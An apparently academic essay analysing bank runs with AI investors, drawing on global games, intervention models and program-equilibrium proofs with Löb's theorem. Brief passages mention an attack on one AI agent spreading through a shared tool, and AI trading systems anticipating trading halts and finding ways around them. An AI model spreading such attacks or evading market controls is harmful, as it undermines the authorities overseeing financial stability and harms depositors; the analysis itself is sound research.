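People's failed attempts to get out protect the bank in this model, and AI investors remove that protection. They can't raise the threshold above c/b, its value in the basic game, where every attempt succeeds. How much they raise it depends on p, the probability that a person's attempt succeeds. Increasing the share of AI investors from zero to half raises the threshold by 0.10 when p is 0.6, but by only about 0.01 when p is 0.95. Danielsson and Uthemann don't estimate p. It may already be close to 1 for a depositor with a banking app, but it could be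 much lower for someone selling a bond that rarely trades.

The formula also keeps p fixed as the share of AI investors grows. If AI investors used up the available cash or buyers first, people's attempts would fail more often. When half the investors are AI systems, a fall in p from 0.6 to 0.4 would lower the threshold from 0.40 to 0.35. It is also hard to believe that every AI investor's attempt would succeed if most investors were AI systems and all of them tried to sell at once, because each sale needs a buyer.

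AI investors could also make a bank more fragile without being faster. When every attempt succeeds but the two groups have different costs and returns, the threshold is the average of their c/b ratios, weighted by group size. If half the investors are AI systems with a ratio of 0.8, perhaps because they borrow more, and half are people with a ratio of 0.5, the threshold is 0.65.

In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, speed raises the threshold only because the same number of withdrawal attempts takes more money out of the bank. They describe the effect as preemption, meaning that people run sooner because they expect AI investors to get out ahead of them. But the derivation contains no such race, because everyone moves at once and the payoff from running is 0 however many others leave.

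In a real race, the payoff from selling falls with each seller who has gone before. Danielsson gives the example of Archegos, an investment firm that collapsed in 2021. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. A model needs an order of moves to capture this kind of advantage.

### Models with timing

Abreu and Brunnermeier's 2003 model of bubbles, which Danielsson and Uthemann cite as a parallel, does contain a race. Traders learn one after another that an asset is overpriced, and none of them knows how many others found out earlier. Each gains by holding the asset while its price rises, but wants to sell just before the others do. The bubble lasts because the traders can't synchronise their selling. If faster information lets them all find out within a shorter time, the bubble bursts sooner and at a smaller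 size, which limits the damage. This is a different result from a higher run threshold.

In He and Xiong's 2012 model of debt runs, a firm's lenders can leave only when their own loans mature, and the loans mature at different times. A lender who renews is locked in while other loans come due, so it may leave a sound firm for fear that later lenders will. All the lenders can see the firm's condition, yet the model has only one threshold for leaving, because that condition keeps changing and the lenders decide at different times. A faster program would gain little, since the contract sets the date on which it can leave. Speed matters more for deposits and fund shares that their owners can redeem at any time.

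Koh and colleagues separate how fast agents learn from how fast they react to each other. In their game, keeping a deposit pays θ plus the share of agents who kept theirs in the previous period, and withdrawing pays c. With c = 1, agents that learn slowly end up keeping their deposits if θ is above 0.5 and withdrawing them if θ is below 0.5, whatever happened at the start.

If everyone learns θ exactly in the first period, an early wave of withdrawals can sustain itself and bring down a strong bank. With θ = 0.6 and only 20% of deposits left after a shock, keeping a deposit pays 0.8, so everyone withdraws. Fast learning can also save a weak bank. With θ = 0.4 and 75% of deposits still there, keeping a deposit pays 1.15, so everyone stays at a bank that slow learners would have left. Accurate signals preserve the effect of the initial shock better when they arrive early than when they arrive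 later.

Faster reactions have the opposite effect. If agents learn at the same rate per hour but respond to each other after shorter and shorter delays, the outcome approaches that of the game in which everyone moves at once, and the initial shock matters less. AI would probably speed up both learning and reacting, so its effect in this model depends on which it speeds up more.

Koh and colleagues also find a version of the all-or-nothing result over time. In one of their examples, a bank with θ = 0.6 starts with 20% of its deposits, and agents receive a new independent signal in every period. If each signal has a standard deviation of 0.01, their equations imply that for more than 200 periods almost nobody returns, and then the share of agents keeping deposits rises from 10% to 90% in fewer than ten. If the standard deviation is 1, the share rises in small steps. The long delay and sudden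 change can also occur in reverse, when a run begins. Because this game has only one equilibrium, the sudden change is not a switch between equilibria, so a sudden run by programs would not be good evidence of a self-fulfilling panic.

This repeated game is closer than the one-shot model to what Danielsson describes in his slides. One AI system withdraws, prices move, and the other systems treat the movement as information and follow. If they keep learning, those price movements also train them, and they can settle on either a crisis or a calm outcome. He expects crises to take minutes or hours instead of the days or weeks they used to take. But in his timeline, programs react within seconds while margin calls and strains at clearing houses still take hours to days, so faster programs may speed up only part of a crisis.

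Past bank runs may be a poor guide to how fast programs would learn. Koh and colleagues cite a historical study of American banks by Correia, Luck and Verner, which found that depositors tended to react slowly when the risk of failure rose. In the model, when learning is slow, a bank's strength alone determines whether it fails.

### Shared models and cascades

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, give similar warnings based on a different argument. They study groups of AI agents built on the same underlying model. In their main example, each agent has its own random loss, averaging 0.15. There is also a 3% chance that every agent loses an additional 1 at the same time, for instance because of a faulty model update. The expected loss is 0.18 per agent. In a large group the individual losses average out, but the average loss in the worst 5% of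 cases is 0.75, however many agents there are. This calculation describes correlated error, since no agent reacts to another.

The agents then respond to each other. Each agent's loss rises by λ for every one-unit rise in the others' average loss, which multiplies the total by 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.6, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases rises from 0.75 to 1.875. Cooper and John describe the same kind of multiplier. As long as λ is below 1, there is only one solution and no self-fulfilling alternative. The agents don't choose λ or form expectations about each other, and the linear rule excludes the tipping points that produce several equilibria in a run game.

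The most surprising of these results is that average loss can rise under stress even when agents share neither a model nor a common loss. If λ is 0.1 in normal times and 0.6 under stress, the average loss is about 0.17 in normal times and 0.375 under stress. Suppose stress occurs 3% of the time. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases then exceeds the expected loss by about 0.12 if all agents face the same stress. Splitting them into groups that face stress independently reduces this excess, but slowly, and it is still 0.023 with 16 groups. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that nobody has tested whether AI agents follow each other more under stress, and all their parameter values are illustrative.

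In their model of cascades, one harmful event raises the rate of further events at other agents, as when an attack that worked on one agent spreads through a shared tool. If each event directly triggers η others on average, the long-run rate of events is 1/(1 − η) times what it would be without triggering. The rate doubles at η = 0.5 and is ten times as high at η = 0.9. At η = 1 or above, there is no stable rate. Cutting a uniform group into m isolated blocks divides η by m.

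None of these results depends on strategic reasoning, so simple rule-based programs could also produce a cascade. Strategic choices enter only in later chapters on cyberattacks, where an attacker picks targets and firms decide how much to spend on prevention. The warning about shared models is more robust than the one about self-fulfilling runs because it requires less of the agents, but it concerns a different problem.

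The difference affects which remedies can work. A credible promise of support can prevent a run by changing expectations, but it has no effect on a mechanical cascade unless the programs' rules take the promise into account. Using different models reduces the harm from one faulty update, but entirely different programs can still cause a run on a bank with θ = 0.4.

Nagaraj and Lee point out that a hidden common factor, contagion and mutual response can all make losses rise together, so data on total losses won't show which problem a market has. They suggest telling these causes apart by changing which agents can communicate, or how strongly agents respond to each other, and measuring what happens.

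## Models of expected intervention

In the basic game with small private errors, a sound bank fails if its resilience is below c/b, the cost of staying divided by the return. If staying costs 0.5 and returns 1, this threshold is 0.5. An authority can lower it by changing what agents expect to happen if many of them run. The thresholds here for that game are illustrative calculations, not published results or estimates from data.

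### What a promise is worth

Suppose everyone knows that the authority will add 0.2 to the bank's resilience, for instance by lending it enough cash to pay another 20% of depositors. The bank then fails only if the share of runners exceeds θ + 0.2. An agent at the cutoff still regards every share of runners as equally likely, so it puts the chance of survival at θ* + 0.2. It is indifferent when this equals 0.5, so the threshold θ* is 0.3.

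If the authority will lend with probability one-half, the agent averages the cases with and without the loan. The chance of survival is θ* + 0.1, and the threshold is 0.4. A guaranteed loan of half the size would give the same threshold. In this range, support of size s that arrives with probability q lowers the threshold by q × s.

The authority could instead leave the bank alone and cover 80% of a stayer's loss if the bank fails. A stayer then gains 0.5 if the bank survives and loses 0.1 if it fails, so an agent is indifferent between staying and leaving at a survival probability of 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. With full insurance, a stayer can't lose and the threshold falls to 0. Sound banks then suffer no runs, so the insurer pays nothing for them, but it still has to compensate anyone who stayed at an insolvent bank.

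| What agents expect | Threshold (θ*) |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.50 |
| One-half chance of support worth 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Certain support worth 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Insurance of 80% of a stayer's loss | 0.17 |
| Full insurance | 0 |

The insurance figures follow from a formula in *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?* (Sákovics and Steiner, 2012), which gives the threshold as (c − ci)/(b − ci) when insurance covers a share i of the loss. The threshold falls faster as coverage rises. Insuring the first half of the loss lowers it from 0.5 to 0.33, and insuring the second half lowers it to 0.

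If signal errors have a range of 0.1, the 0.2 loan itself saves only banks with θ between 0.30 and about 0.32, which could not otherwise pay the agents who run. Stronger banks, up to θ = 0.5, survive because agents expect the loan and so don't run. An authority that was bluffing would save nearly all the same banks, provided that agents believed it. Below 0.3, everyone runs and the loan is too small to help.

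When everybody knew θ exactly, a possible complete rescue removed the run equilibrium only if the probability of rescue, q, was above one half. With small private errors, the threshold is (0.5 − q)/(1 − q) for any q up to one half. A 20% chance of rescue lowers it from 0.5 to about 0.38, and a 40% chance lowers it to 0.17. Insurance of 80% gives the same threshold as a 40% chance of rescue, because each is worth 0.4 on average to someone who stays at a bank that would otherwise fail.

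### Deposit insurance and suspension

Deposit insurance in Diamond and Dybvig's model depends on the government's ability to wait until it has seen total withdrawals and then tax the people who withdrew. A bank can't do this because it has to pay each person in the queue before it knows how many more will come. The tax lets the government honour the guarantee without calling in more loans, even when nobody knows in advance how many depositors will need cash.

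Suspending withdrawals is simpler. Suppose the bank in the earlier example, where 25 of the 100 depositors need cash early, announces that it will stop after 25 withdrawals and resume when the loans mature. It will then always have $10,500 for the other 75, or $140 each. A depositor who can wait does better by waiting, whatever the others do, so no run starts and the bank never has to suspend.

This rule relies on the bank knowing that exactly 25 depositors need cash. If the number could be 25 or 35, a 26th withdrawal might not mean that a run has started, and suspending at that point could leave ten people without cash they need.

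### Whom to support first

An authority with a limited budget may have to choose whom to help. Sákovics and Steiner let groups of agents differ in how much they gain if the others cooperate and in how much their own actions matter. For runs, each group g has a size m, a weight w (how much one member's exit weakens the bank), a cost of staying c and a return b. With very accurate private signals, the threshold is

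θ* = Σ m_g w_g c_g / b_g.

If the authority pays a small amount to each member of a group that stays, every dollar lowers the threshold in proportion to w/b. The authority should therefore start with agents whose exit does a lot of damage but who gain little from the bank's survival.

Suppose half the agents have b = 1, half have b = 2, and all have c = 0.5 and the same weight. The threshold is then 0.375. Paying 0.2 to each stayer in the low-return group lowers it to 0.275, while paying the same amount to each stayer in the high-return group lowers it only to 0.325. Subsidising the low-return group works better even though the high-return agents were already closer to staying. High-return agents have more to gain if others stay, so they respond strongly once the low-return group becomes more reliable.

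Sákovics and Steiner compare this with shopping malls, where department stores pay low rents because they attract customers to the other shops but depend little on those shops. Their result doesn't depend on the size of a group or on how accurate its information is. Programs might therefore deserve priority because they can leave more easily, but not merely because they know more. If AI investors always succeed in getting out and people succeed 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, a dollar paid to an AI investor lowers the threshold about 1.7 times as much as a dollar paid to a person with the same return.

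However, faster decisions alone may not justify extra support. In the model in Guimaraes and Jardanovski's *Who matters in dynamic coordination problems?*, agents also differ in how often they can change their action. The best subsidy doesn't depend on this frequency. At each moment, it compensates each agent for its effect on the others.

These subsidies cost money when they succeed, because the authority has to pay everyone who stays, whereas insurance pays out only when a bank fails. Sákovics and Steiner find that, over a realistic range of interest rates, a small insurance budget should go to the depositors with the highest promised rates. But those rates are fixed in their model. In practice, insuring high-rate accounts would attract more money to them, particularly from programs that search for the best insured rate, and would let risky banks fund themselves cheaply.

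### Freezes that come too late

Suspension prevents runs only if depositors believe that the authority would go through with it. *Bank Runs and Institutions* (Ennis and Keister, 2007 working paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2009) examines what a well-meaning authority would do once a run had started.

In the earlier example, 25 depositors have just received $120 each and others are still asking for their money. Since everyone ran, probably only about six of those 25 needed it urgently. About 19 people with urgent needs are still in the queue, and a complete freeze would leave them with nothing. The authority now has a strong reason to let withdrawals continue for a while, even though it would have liked everyone to believe it wouldn't.

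A freeze can be delayed somewhat without harm, because the bank can pay 50 depositors $120 each and still have $120 for each of the other 50 when its loans mature. If patient depositors expect a freeze before the bank has paid 50 people, they are better off waiting. If they expect one later, they should join the run. The authority's willingness to help people in need can therefore cause the run it is responding to.

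Ennis and Keister derive when this happens. Let π be the share of depositors who need cash early, R the return on a loan at maturity, τ the share of its value that the bank loses by calling it early, and γ a measure of depositors' risk aversion between 0 and 1. Under the freeze that is best for depositors once a run has begun, a run is an equilibrium if and only if

π ≥ ((1 − γ)/γ) × (R/(1 − τ) − 1).

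With R = 1.5 and τ = 0.2, the right side is 0.375 if γ is 0.7 and about 0.22 if γ is 0.8. If a quarter of depositors need cash early, the authority would freeze soon enough to prevent a run when γ is 0.7 but not when it is 0.8. More risk-averse depositors suffer more from being left with nothing, so the authority waits longer before freezing.

Better information about who needs cash can make a bank more vulnerable to runs. In Ennis and Keister's model, courts identify the depositors with urgent needs after a freeze, at no cost, and order the bank to pay them in full. These payments use up money that would have gone to depositors who waited. With R = 1.5, γ = 0.75 and loans that lose 70% of their value if the bank calls them early, a freeze alone rules out runs whatever the share of depositors with urgent needs, but adding the courts makes a run possible once that share reaches about 18%.

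Sákovics and Steiner conclude that a partial freeze should block the depositors who gain least from the bank's survival and let the more patient ones withdraw, if the aim is to allow as many valuable withdrawals as possible without making a run more likely. The patient depositors are then more willing to stay because they know the others can't get out. This conclusion is uncomfortable too, because a government would find it hard to defend a rule that locks in the people with the most pressing needs.

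Automation could solve part of this problem. If code carries out the freeze and nobody can override it, the threat to freeze early becomes credible. But if the code misclassified an ordinary surge in withdrawals as a run, nobody could stop it from locking out people who need their money.

### Leaving before a gate closes

A freeze also causes trouble if agents expect it but can still leave beforehand. Funds call a temporary stop on redemptions a *gate*. In the basic game, a gate already in force that lets only 60% of attempted exits succeed lowers the threshold to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A gate expected tomorrow raises the threshold if everyone can still leave today, because staying now carries the additional risk of being stuck. If that risk reduces the payoff from staying by 0.15 on average, the threshold rises to 0.65.

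Even a small chance of a gate, which blocks withdrawals, can be enough to make investors leave. Suppose a fund pays 4% a year, or about 0.011% a day, and being stuck would cost an investor 1% of its money. The investor gains by leaving today if it puts the chance of a gate tomorrow above 1.1%. As more investors leave, a gate becomes more likely, which gives the rest a better reason to leave. The possibility of a gate therefore creates its own strategic complementarity, even if the fund's assets are sound.

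*Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs* (Cipriani, Martin and colleagues, 2014) models a fund in which some investors learn that the assets may have suffered a shock, and will find out later how bad it is. In certain cases, these investors would wait for that news if the fund couldn't impose gates or fees, but leave at once if it could. Once a crisis has begun, imposing a gate can be the best choice for the fund's own investors, so the fund can't easily promise not to impose one. The fund also ignores the damage that an early run does to other funds and markets.

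Redemption fees can cause the same problem. Huang and Keister (2023), in *Preventing Runs with Redemption Fees*, model a fund that charges a fee only after its liquid assets fall below a set level. Investors who may need their money tomorrow then have a reason to withdraw it today, before the fee applies. They compare this with a fee that varies with current redemptions even in normal times, so that investors who leave during an early surge also pay. Economists at the New York Fed similarly argued in a January 2022 post on its blog, Liberty Street Economics, that swing pricing can make money market funds less vulnerable without causing preemptive runs. Swing pricing adjusts the price investors receive so that those who leave bear the cost of selling the fund's assets.

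*Redemption fees and gates in the lab* (Kiss, Rosa García and Voellmy, 2025) tested fees and gates on human participants who could withdraw before either took effect. According to the journal version, gates did not reduce the tendency to run, and fees reduced it only slightly and after some time. This supports the theoretical concern about gates, but not the stronger prediction that gates can cause runs that wouldn't otherwise happen.

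Faster agents have less reason to leave early, because they can wait until the trigger is close. But if many agents make the same calculation, they will all try to leave just before the trigger, and most may be too late.

### Support that reveals weakness

An authority often knows more than depositors do about a bank's condition, so its decision to help also gives them information about the bank. If they conclude that the authority would help only a weak bank, the help may do more harm than good.

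In the earlier example with public information, private signals had a standard deviation of 0.1, the public signal had a standard deviation of 0.25, and the threshold was 0.5 when the public signal was 0.5. Suppose the authority announces support worth 0.1, and agents respond as if the public signal had fallen to 0.3. The threshold rises to about 0.56, so banks with θ between 0.50 and 0.56 fail because of the announcement. If agents responded as if the public signal had fallen only to 0.4, the support would still help.

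That calculation takes agents' interpretation of the announcement as given. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) derives the interpretation and the policy together. In its model, an authority knows its own strength and can take a costly step that makes an attack less attractive, such as raising interest rates. Agents see what the authority does before deciding whether to attack.

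In one equilibrium, the authority never acts, agents learn nothing from its inaction, and the outcome is the same as in the ordinary global game. In other equilibria, agents treat a particular rate rise as a sign that an attack would fail. Authorities of intermediate strength then raise rates by that amount, and agents don't attack. The weakest authorities find the rise too expensive, and the strongest don't need it. Agents who see the rise can therefore infer that the authority is neither one of the weakest nor one of the strongest.

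How forcefully the authority has to act depends on what agents expect, and their expectations depend on what they think it would do. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan call this a policy trap. With private information alone, the game has one equilibrium, but the authority's attempt to influence the game restores several. There can still be several equilibria even if each agent observes the policy with a little private noise.

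The problem is less serious when support starts by rule than when an authority decides case by case, because a case-by-case decision inevitably reveals something that isn't already public. If a published formula triggers a loan whenever prices fall by 10%, the loan reveals only the price fall, which everyone can already see.

### Bailouts and collective moral hazard

Expected support also affects decisions that agents make long before any run. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) studies banks that can fund long-term assets with short-term debt. In a crisis, the authority can cut interest rates, which helps every bank at once but harms the rest of the economy. The cut is worth that harm only if most banks are in trouble.

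Suppose a bank gains 2 from the risky funding if there is a rescue and loses 3 if there isn't, and the authority steps in only when more than half of all banks are in trouble. Each bank should then do what it expects the others to do, so it is an equilibrium for all banks to be careful and also for all of them to take the risk. The expected bailout makes risk-taking a strategic complement, even if the banks' funding choices don't otherwise affect each other.

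This mechanism applies directly to programs that choose funding or investments. They wouldn't need to communicate or understand the policy. A program trained only on past returns could learn that popular risks end less badly than unusual ones. It would need enough past rescues to learn from, which is doubtful for severe crises but more plausible for small ones.

Todd Keister, in a New York Fed paper on bailouts, finds that expecting a bailout leads financial institutions to hold too little cash and makes the system more fragile. He also finds that banning bailouts can make institutions hold too much cash, and may even make a crisis more likely, because investors lose the protection that gave them a reason to keep their money invested. A tax on short-term debt, he finds, can improve both the use of resources and financial stability, because it discourages risky funding in advance and lets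 the authority keep the option to help.

### The case for triggered facilities

Most central banks decide on emergency support case by case. Danielsson and Uthemann want part of it to start automatically. They proposed automatic standing facilities in 2024 and describe them most fully in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025). When market indicators reached preset levels, banks would get access to central-bank cash and securities without needing approval each time. Other firms with a large role in important markets might get access too. Borrowers would provide collateral, and the central bank would lend less than the collateral's market value to protect itself against losses.

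Their main argument for automating intervention is speed. If programs can complete a run in minutes, a committee that needs hours will act too late, and programs that expect this delay will disregard the committee's intention to help. Danielsson, in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, suggests releasing cash while private AI systems are still deciding whether to run. The time-inconsistency that Ennis and Keister describe is another reason to automate, even in slow crises, because an automatic commitment is harder to abandon once a run has started.

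Danielsson and Uthemann also claim that such facilities can rule out bad equilibria. If programs know that the central bank will step in after prices fall by a certain amount, they won't coordinate on selling strategies that are profitable only if prices fall further. They write that automatic facilities "cap the price drop and raise the cut-off", but "raise" looks like a slip. In their notation, agents run when their signals are below the cutoff, so raising it would cause more runs. Their argument implies that the cutoff should fall, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. If a cap on price falls reduces a stayer's loss from 0.5 to 0.1, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.17, the same as with 80% insurance.

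They don't include the facility in their equations, and the claim about bad equilibria is too strong for a facility of limited size. In the earlier example, a precise public signal of 0.5 allowed three equilibria, and adding known support of 0.2 leaves only the good one. But all three return if the public signal falls to 0.3, with every threshold lower by 0.2. The facility therefore shifts the range of public signals that allow a self-fulfilling run down by 0.2. Removing that range would take enough support to withstand the exit of every agent.

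The trigger matters as much as the amount. Suppose the facility adds 0.2 to resilience but starts only after 40% of agents have withdrawn. A bank that can withstand only 35% fails before help arrives. The threshold is then 0.4, compared with 0.3 when support is available from the start. If the facility starts after 50% have withdrawn, it has no effect, because banks below 0.5 fail before it starts and stronger ones would have survived without it. In both cases, the threshold would be the same even if support were unlimited.

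Support that starts only after a large run therefore preserves strategic complementarity up to the trigger, because each withdrawal still brings a weak bank closer to failure and gives others more reason to leave. Complementarity disappears only once unlimited support has begun. Close to the trigger it may reverse, because one more withdrawal can help those who stay by starting the support. The standard proofs of a single threshold don't cover such games. Basing the trigger on an earlier indicator, such as the price of insuring against a bank's default, would avoid some of this but would also cause more false alarms.

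If the trigger is published, a fund with suitable collateral could sell enough to push prices to it and then borrow on good terms. Collateral rules make this less profitable, but they also exclude firms without suitable collateral, which still have every reason to run. Commitment does not solve Farhi and Tirole's problem either. A facility that responds to market-wide indicators helps firms only when many get into trouble together, so it rewards taking the same risks as everyone else.

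### Can programs predict the authority?

Danielsson and Uthemann claim that AI systems can't learn authorities' reactions from past data. This seems to conflict with their argument that these systems will consider the authorities' expected response when deciding whether to run, and could anticipate trading halts and find ways around them.

Separating rules from discretion resolves part of the conflict. A program can predict a trading halt from its published conditions, without a history of crises, but it can't predict an emergency loan this way when officials decide case by case.

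For discretionary support, the claims are compatible only in a weaker sense. A program has to act on some estimate of the authority's response, even a poor one. In the game with support worth 0.2, the threshold is 0.5 − 0.2q, where q is the probability that agents attach to the support. If agents set q at zero although the authority is certain to help, banks with θ between 0.3 and 0.5 fail unnecessarily. If agents are certain of help that isn't coming, nearly all of those banks survive. Too much confidence does little harm within this game, but it does harm earlier, when firms take risks because they expect a rescue.

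This is the best argument for a triggered facility, since a written commitment replaces a bad prediction with a rule that programs can read. It also weakens the argument that AI systems will outwit the authorities in general. The systems can plan around a published rule, but by Danielsson and Uthemann's own account they have little basis for predicting discretionary intervention.

Danielsson and Uthemann also propose direct links that would let the authority's AI query private systems about how they would respond to a shock or a policy. The authority could use the answers to help set its triggers. But a firm that knows how the authority will use the answers has a reason to supply ones that suit the firm, and repeated queries about one policy would reveal that the authority is considering it.

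The traditional defence of deliberate ambiguity is that firms take fewer risks if they can't count on a rescue. In the run game, ambiguity makes runs more likely whenever it lowers the average estimate of q. Disagreement about q does not by itself have this effect. If half the agents put the chance of a complete rescue at 40% and half at zero, and everyone knows this, Sákovics and Steiner's averaging method gives a threshold of 0.33. If all the agents put it at 20%, the threshold is about 0.38. But when programs share a model, ambiguity may lead them all to make the same large error in estimating q, rather than produce a spread of estimates.

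An authority could also be clear about some things and vague about others. It might commit in advance to lend immediately against good collateral, but leave open whether it would rescue a firm that had none. Programs could then rely on the lending in the first minutes of a run, and a firm that had taken large risks would still have reason to doubt that anyone would rescue it.

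## Proofs about agents that read each other's programs

A published rule lets programs work out what an authority will do. If programs can also read each other's code, they can reason about each other in the same way. Open-source game theory studies such programs, mostly in games with two players.

In a two-player run, the depositors have equal accounts at a bank with θ = 0.4, and b = 1 and c = 0.5 as before. If one depositor leaves, the bank loses half its deposits, more than it can withstand. Each depositor gets 0.5 if both stay and 0 if both run, and one who stays alone gets −0.5. If they can't read each other's code, "both stay" and "both run" are equilibria.

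### Program equilibrium

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea of choosing a program instead of an action to Howard (1988). Tennenholtz (2004) formalised it in *Program Equilibrium*. Each owner submits a program that can read the others before it picks an action. The programs form a program equilibrium if no owner can gain by replacing only their own.

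Tennenholtz's main example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of this program cooperate, but if either player submits a different program, the other's program defects. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even when the game is played only once, which is impossible when players choose their actions directly.

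The corresponding program for depositors stays if the other program is identical and otherwise runs. It makes "both stay" a program equilibrium, but "both run" is still one too, because if both owners submit a program that always runs, neither gains by changing it. Tennenholtz also proves that program equilibria can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what the others can't prevent it from getting. A depositor can always get 0 by running, so every common payoff from 0 to 0.5 is possible, and the owners still have to coordinate their choice of programs.

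Comparing code letter by letter is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A software update to just one of the two depositors would therefore cause a run.

### Programs that search for proofs

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that look for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. Each program checks every possible proof of up to k characters. The code doesn't mention payoffs, so the results also apply to the run game, with "stay" for cooperate and "run" for defect:

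- The *run-by-default* program stays if it finds a proof that the other will stay, and otherwise runs. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".
- The *stay-by-default* program runs if it finds a proof that the other will run, and otherwise stays. They call it CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection".

If the proof system proves only true statements, the run-by-default program never stays alone, and the stay-by-default program never runs from a partner that stays. The search limit k matters even in simple cases. Against a program that always runs, a stay-by-default program with a limit of 10 characters stays, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and runs.

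When two run-by-default programs meet, each stays only if it finds a proof that the other stays. Both do stay if k is large enough, although the mutual dependence seems to create an endless regress in which both searches fail. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome, and about 95% of them said that both programs would run. By the same reasoning that shows two run-by-default programs stay, two stay-by-default programs both run.

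### Löb's theorem

The explanation is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. A consistent system can't prove this conditional for every statement, even if everything it proves is true, because by the theorem it would then prove false statements as well. The proof of the conditional therefore has to rely on something specific to S. Critch and colleagues mention Raymond Smullyan's example of a cure that works only if the patient believes in it.

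For the two run-by-default programs, their code supplies the link. Let p[k] be the statement that both stay when their search limit is k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and stay, which makes p[k] true. Write □ₖp[k] for "p[k] has a proof of at most k characters". The bounded version of the theorem then has this form:

If the system proves □ₖp[k] → p[k] for all k above some k₁, there is a k₂ such that it proves p[k] for all k above k₂.

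The argument behind it has four steps:

1. Let L be the sentence "If L has a short proof, then both programs stay." Logic allows a sentence to refer to itself in this way.
2. Suppose L has a short proof. The system can check that proof, which gives a proof that L has one. Together with L, this gives a proof that both programs stay.
3. The new proof is longer but still fits within k characters, so both programs find it and stay. Therefore, if L has a short proof, both programs stay. This is L itself, so steps 2 and 3 have proved L.
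4. That proof of L is short as well, so by step 3 both programs stay.

The proofs fit because their length depends on the number of digits in k, which grows much more slowly than k. Critch and colleagues assume that a proof that checks another proof is longer by at most a fixed factor. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replace this assumption with a weaker bound that they prove for a specific proof system, and the theorem still holds. They verified their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

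The same four steps apply to two stay-by-default programs, with "run" in place of "stay". A proof that both will run makes both run. That proof would have no effect on run-by-default programs, which respond only to a proof of staying. Each pair therefore does the opposite of its default, because a proof can trigger only the non-default action.

| Programs | k too small for any proof | k large enough |
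|---|---|---|
| Two run-by-default | Both run | Both stay |
| Two stay-by-default | Both stay | Both run |
| One of each | Run-by-default runs, stay-by-default stays | Same |

Critch and colleagues conjectured the result for the mixed pair but couldn't prove it. Duclaux and colleagues proved it for their proof system at every k. Swapping "stay" and "run" everywhere turns each program into the other and any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. The run-by-default program never stays while the other runs, so it runs, and the other stays and loses 0.5.

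A program's own rule can also make it run, whatever its partner does. One such rule is "run if you can prove that, if you stay, the other will run". Critch and colleagues list it as an easy example and write that a program with this rule stays when paired with one that always stays. But Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough search limit, it runs against every program. In logic, "if I stay, the other runs" counts as true whenever the program doesn't stay. A proof that the program will run would therefore satisfy its condition for running, and by Löb's theorem this is enough to make it run.

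### Self-fulfilling prophecies and crises

Critch and colleagues call these outcomes self-fulfilling prophecies, because the programs bring an outcome about by verifying that it will happen. They connect these prophecies with economic research on currency, balance-of-payments and debt crises, credit freezes and sudden losses of liquidity. The stay-by-default program also resembles an ordinary bank depositor, who leaves money in the bank until there is good reason to expect others to withdraw, though Critch and colleagues don't list bank runs.

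"Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs" warns that institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other may stop cooperating once they become transparent. It suggests that an institution move from policies like CUPOD (cooperate unless there is proof of defection) to policies like DUPOC (defect unless there is proof of cooperation) before revealing how it works. This is risky advice for depositors, because a program like DUPOC withdraws whenever it can't find a proof that the others will stay. A bank whose depositors all used such programs would avoid a run only if their proof searches succeeded.

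The link to real crises is only an analogy, because the people in those crises were not proving theorems about each other's code. Critch and colleagues also quote Paul Krugman, who doubted that the currency crises of the 1990s made a strong case for self-fulfilling crises. He thought it was very hard to distinguish crises that need not have happened from those that reasonable concerns made inevitable.

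In a global game, agents would run on the bank with θ = 0.4, but two run-by-default programs with enough computation stay at that bank, whatever c/b is. This outcome follows from the code and the search limit, and requires no private errors, repeated play or learning.

However, because they ignore payoffs, two stay-by-default programs would run even at a bank with θ above 1, which no run can bring down. A sensible designer would have the program check the bank's strength first. If each program then used a private estimate of θ, its code alone would no longer be enough to predict its choice.

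### What the proofs require

The theorems assume full access to the code that will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues also consider owners who can change what their program does without changing what others observe. If both can do this, the pure program equilibria lead to the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game, so cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma disappears. A run game is affected less, because "both stay" was already an equilibrium of the original game, although "both run" was also one.

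Partial information about the other program can be enough for cooperation. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma with eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency, the share of a program's uncertainty about the other's identity that its information removed. When programs required 80% confidence before cooperating, all equilibria at 47% transparency were mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The sharp threshold depends partly on the outcomes they assumed for two pairs of programs, which they couldn't prove. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

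Computation is a more immediate obstacle, because searching through all possible proofs takes time that grows exponentially with their length. Neither set of theorems gives the value of k at which the outcome changes. Critch and colleagues note that a search could finish in a fraction of a second if it tried the right proof first, but someone must already have found that proof. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what the programs would do in 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, without running the searches. The other nine pairings depend on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that a search has failed.

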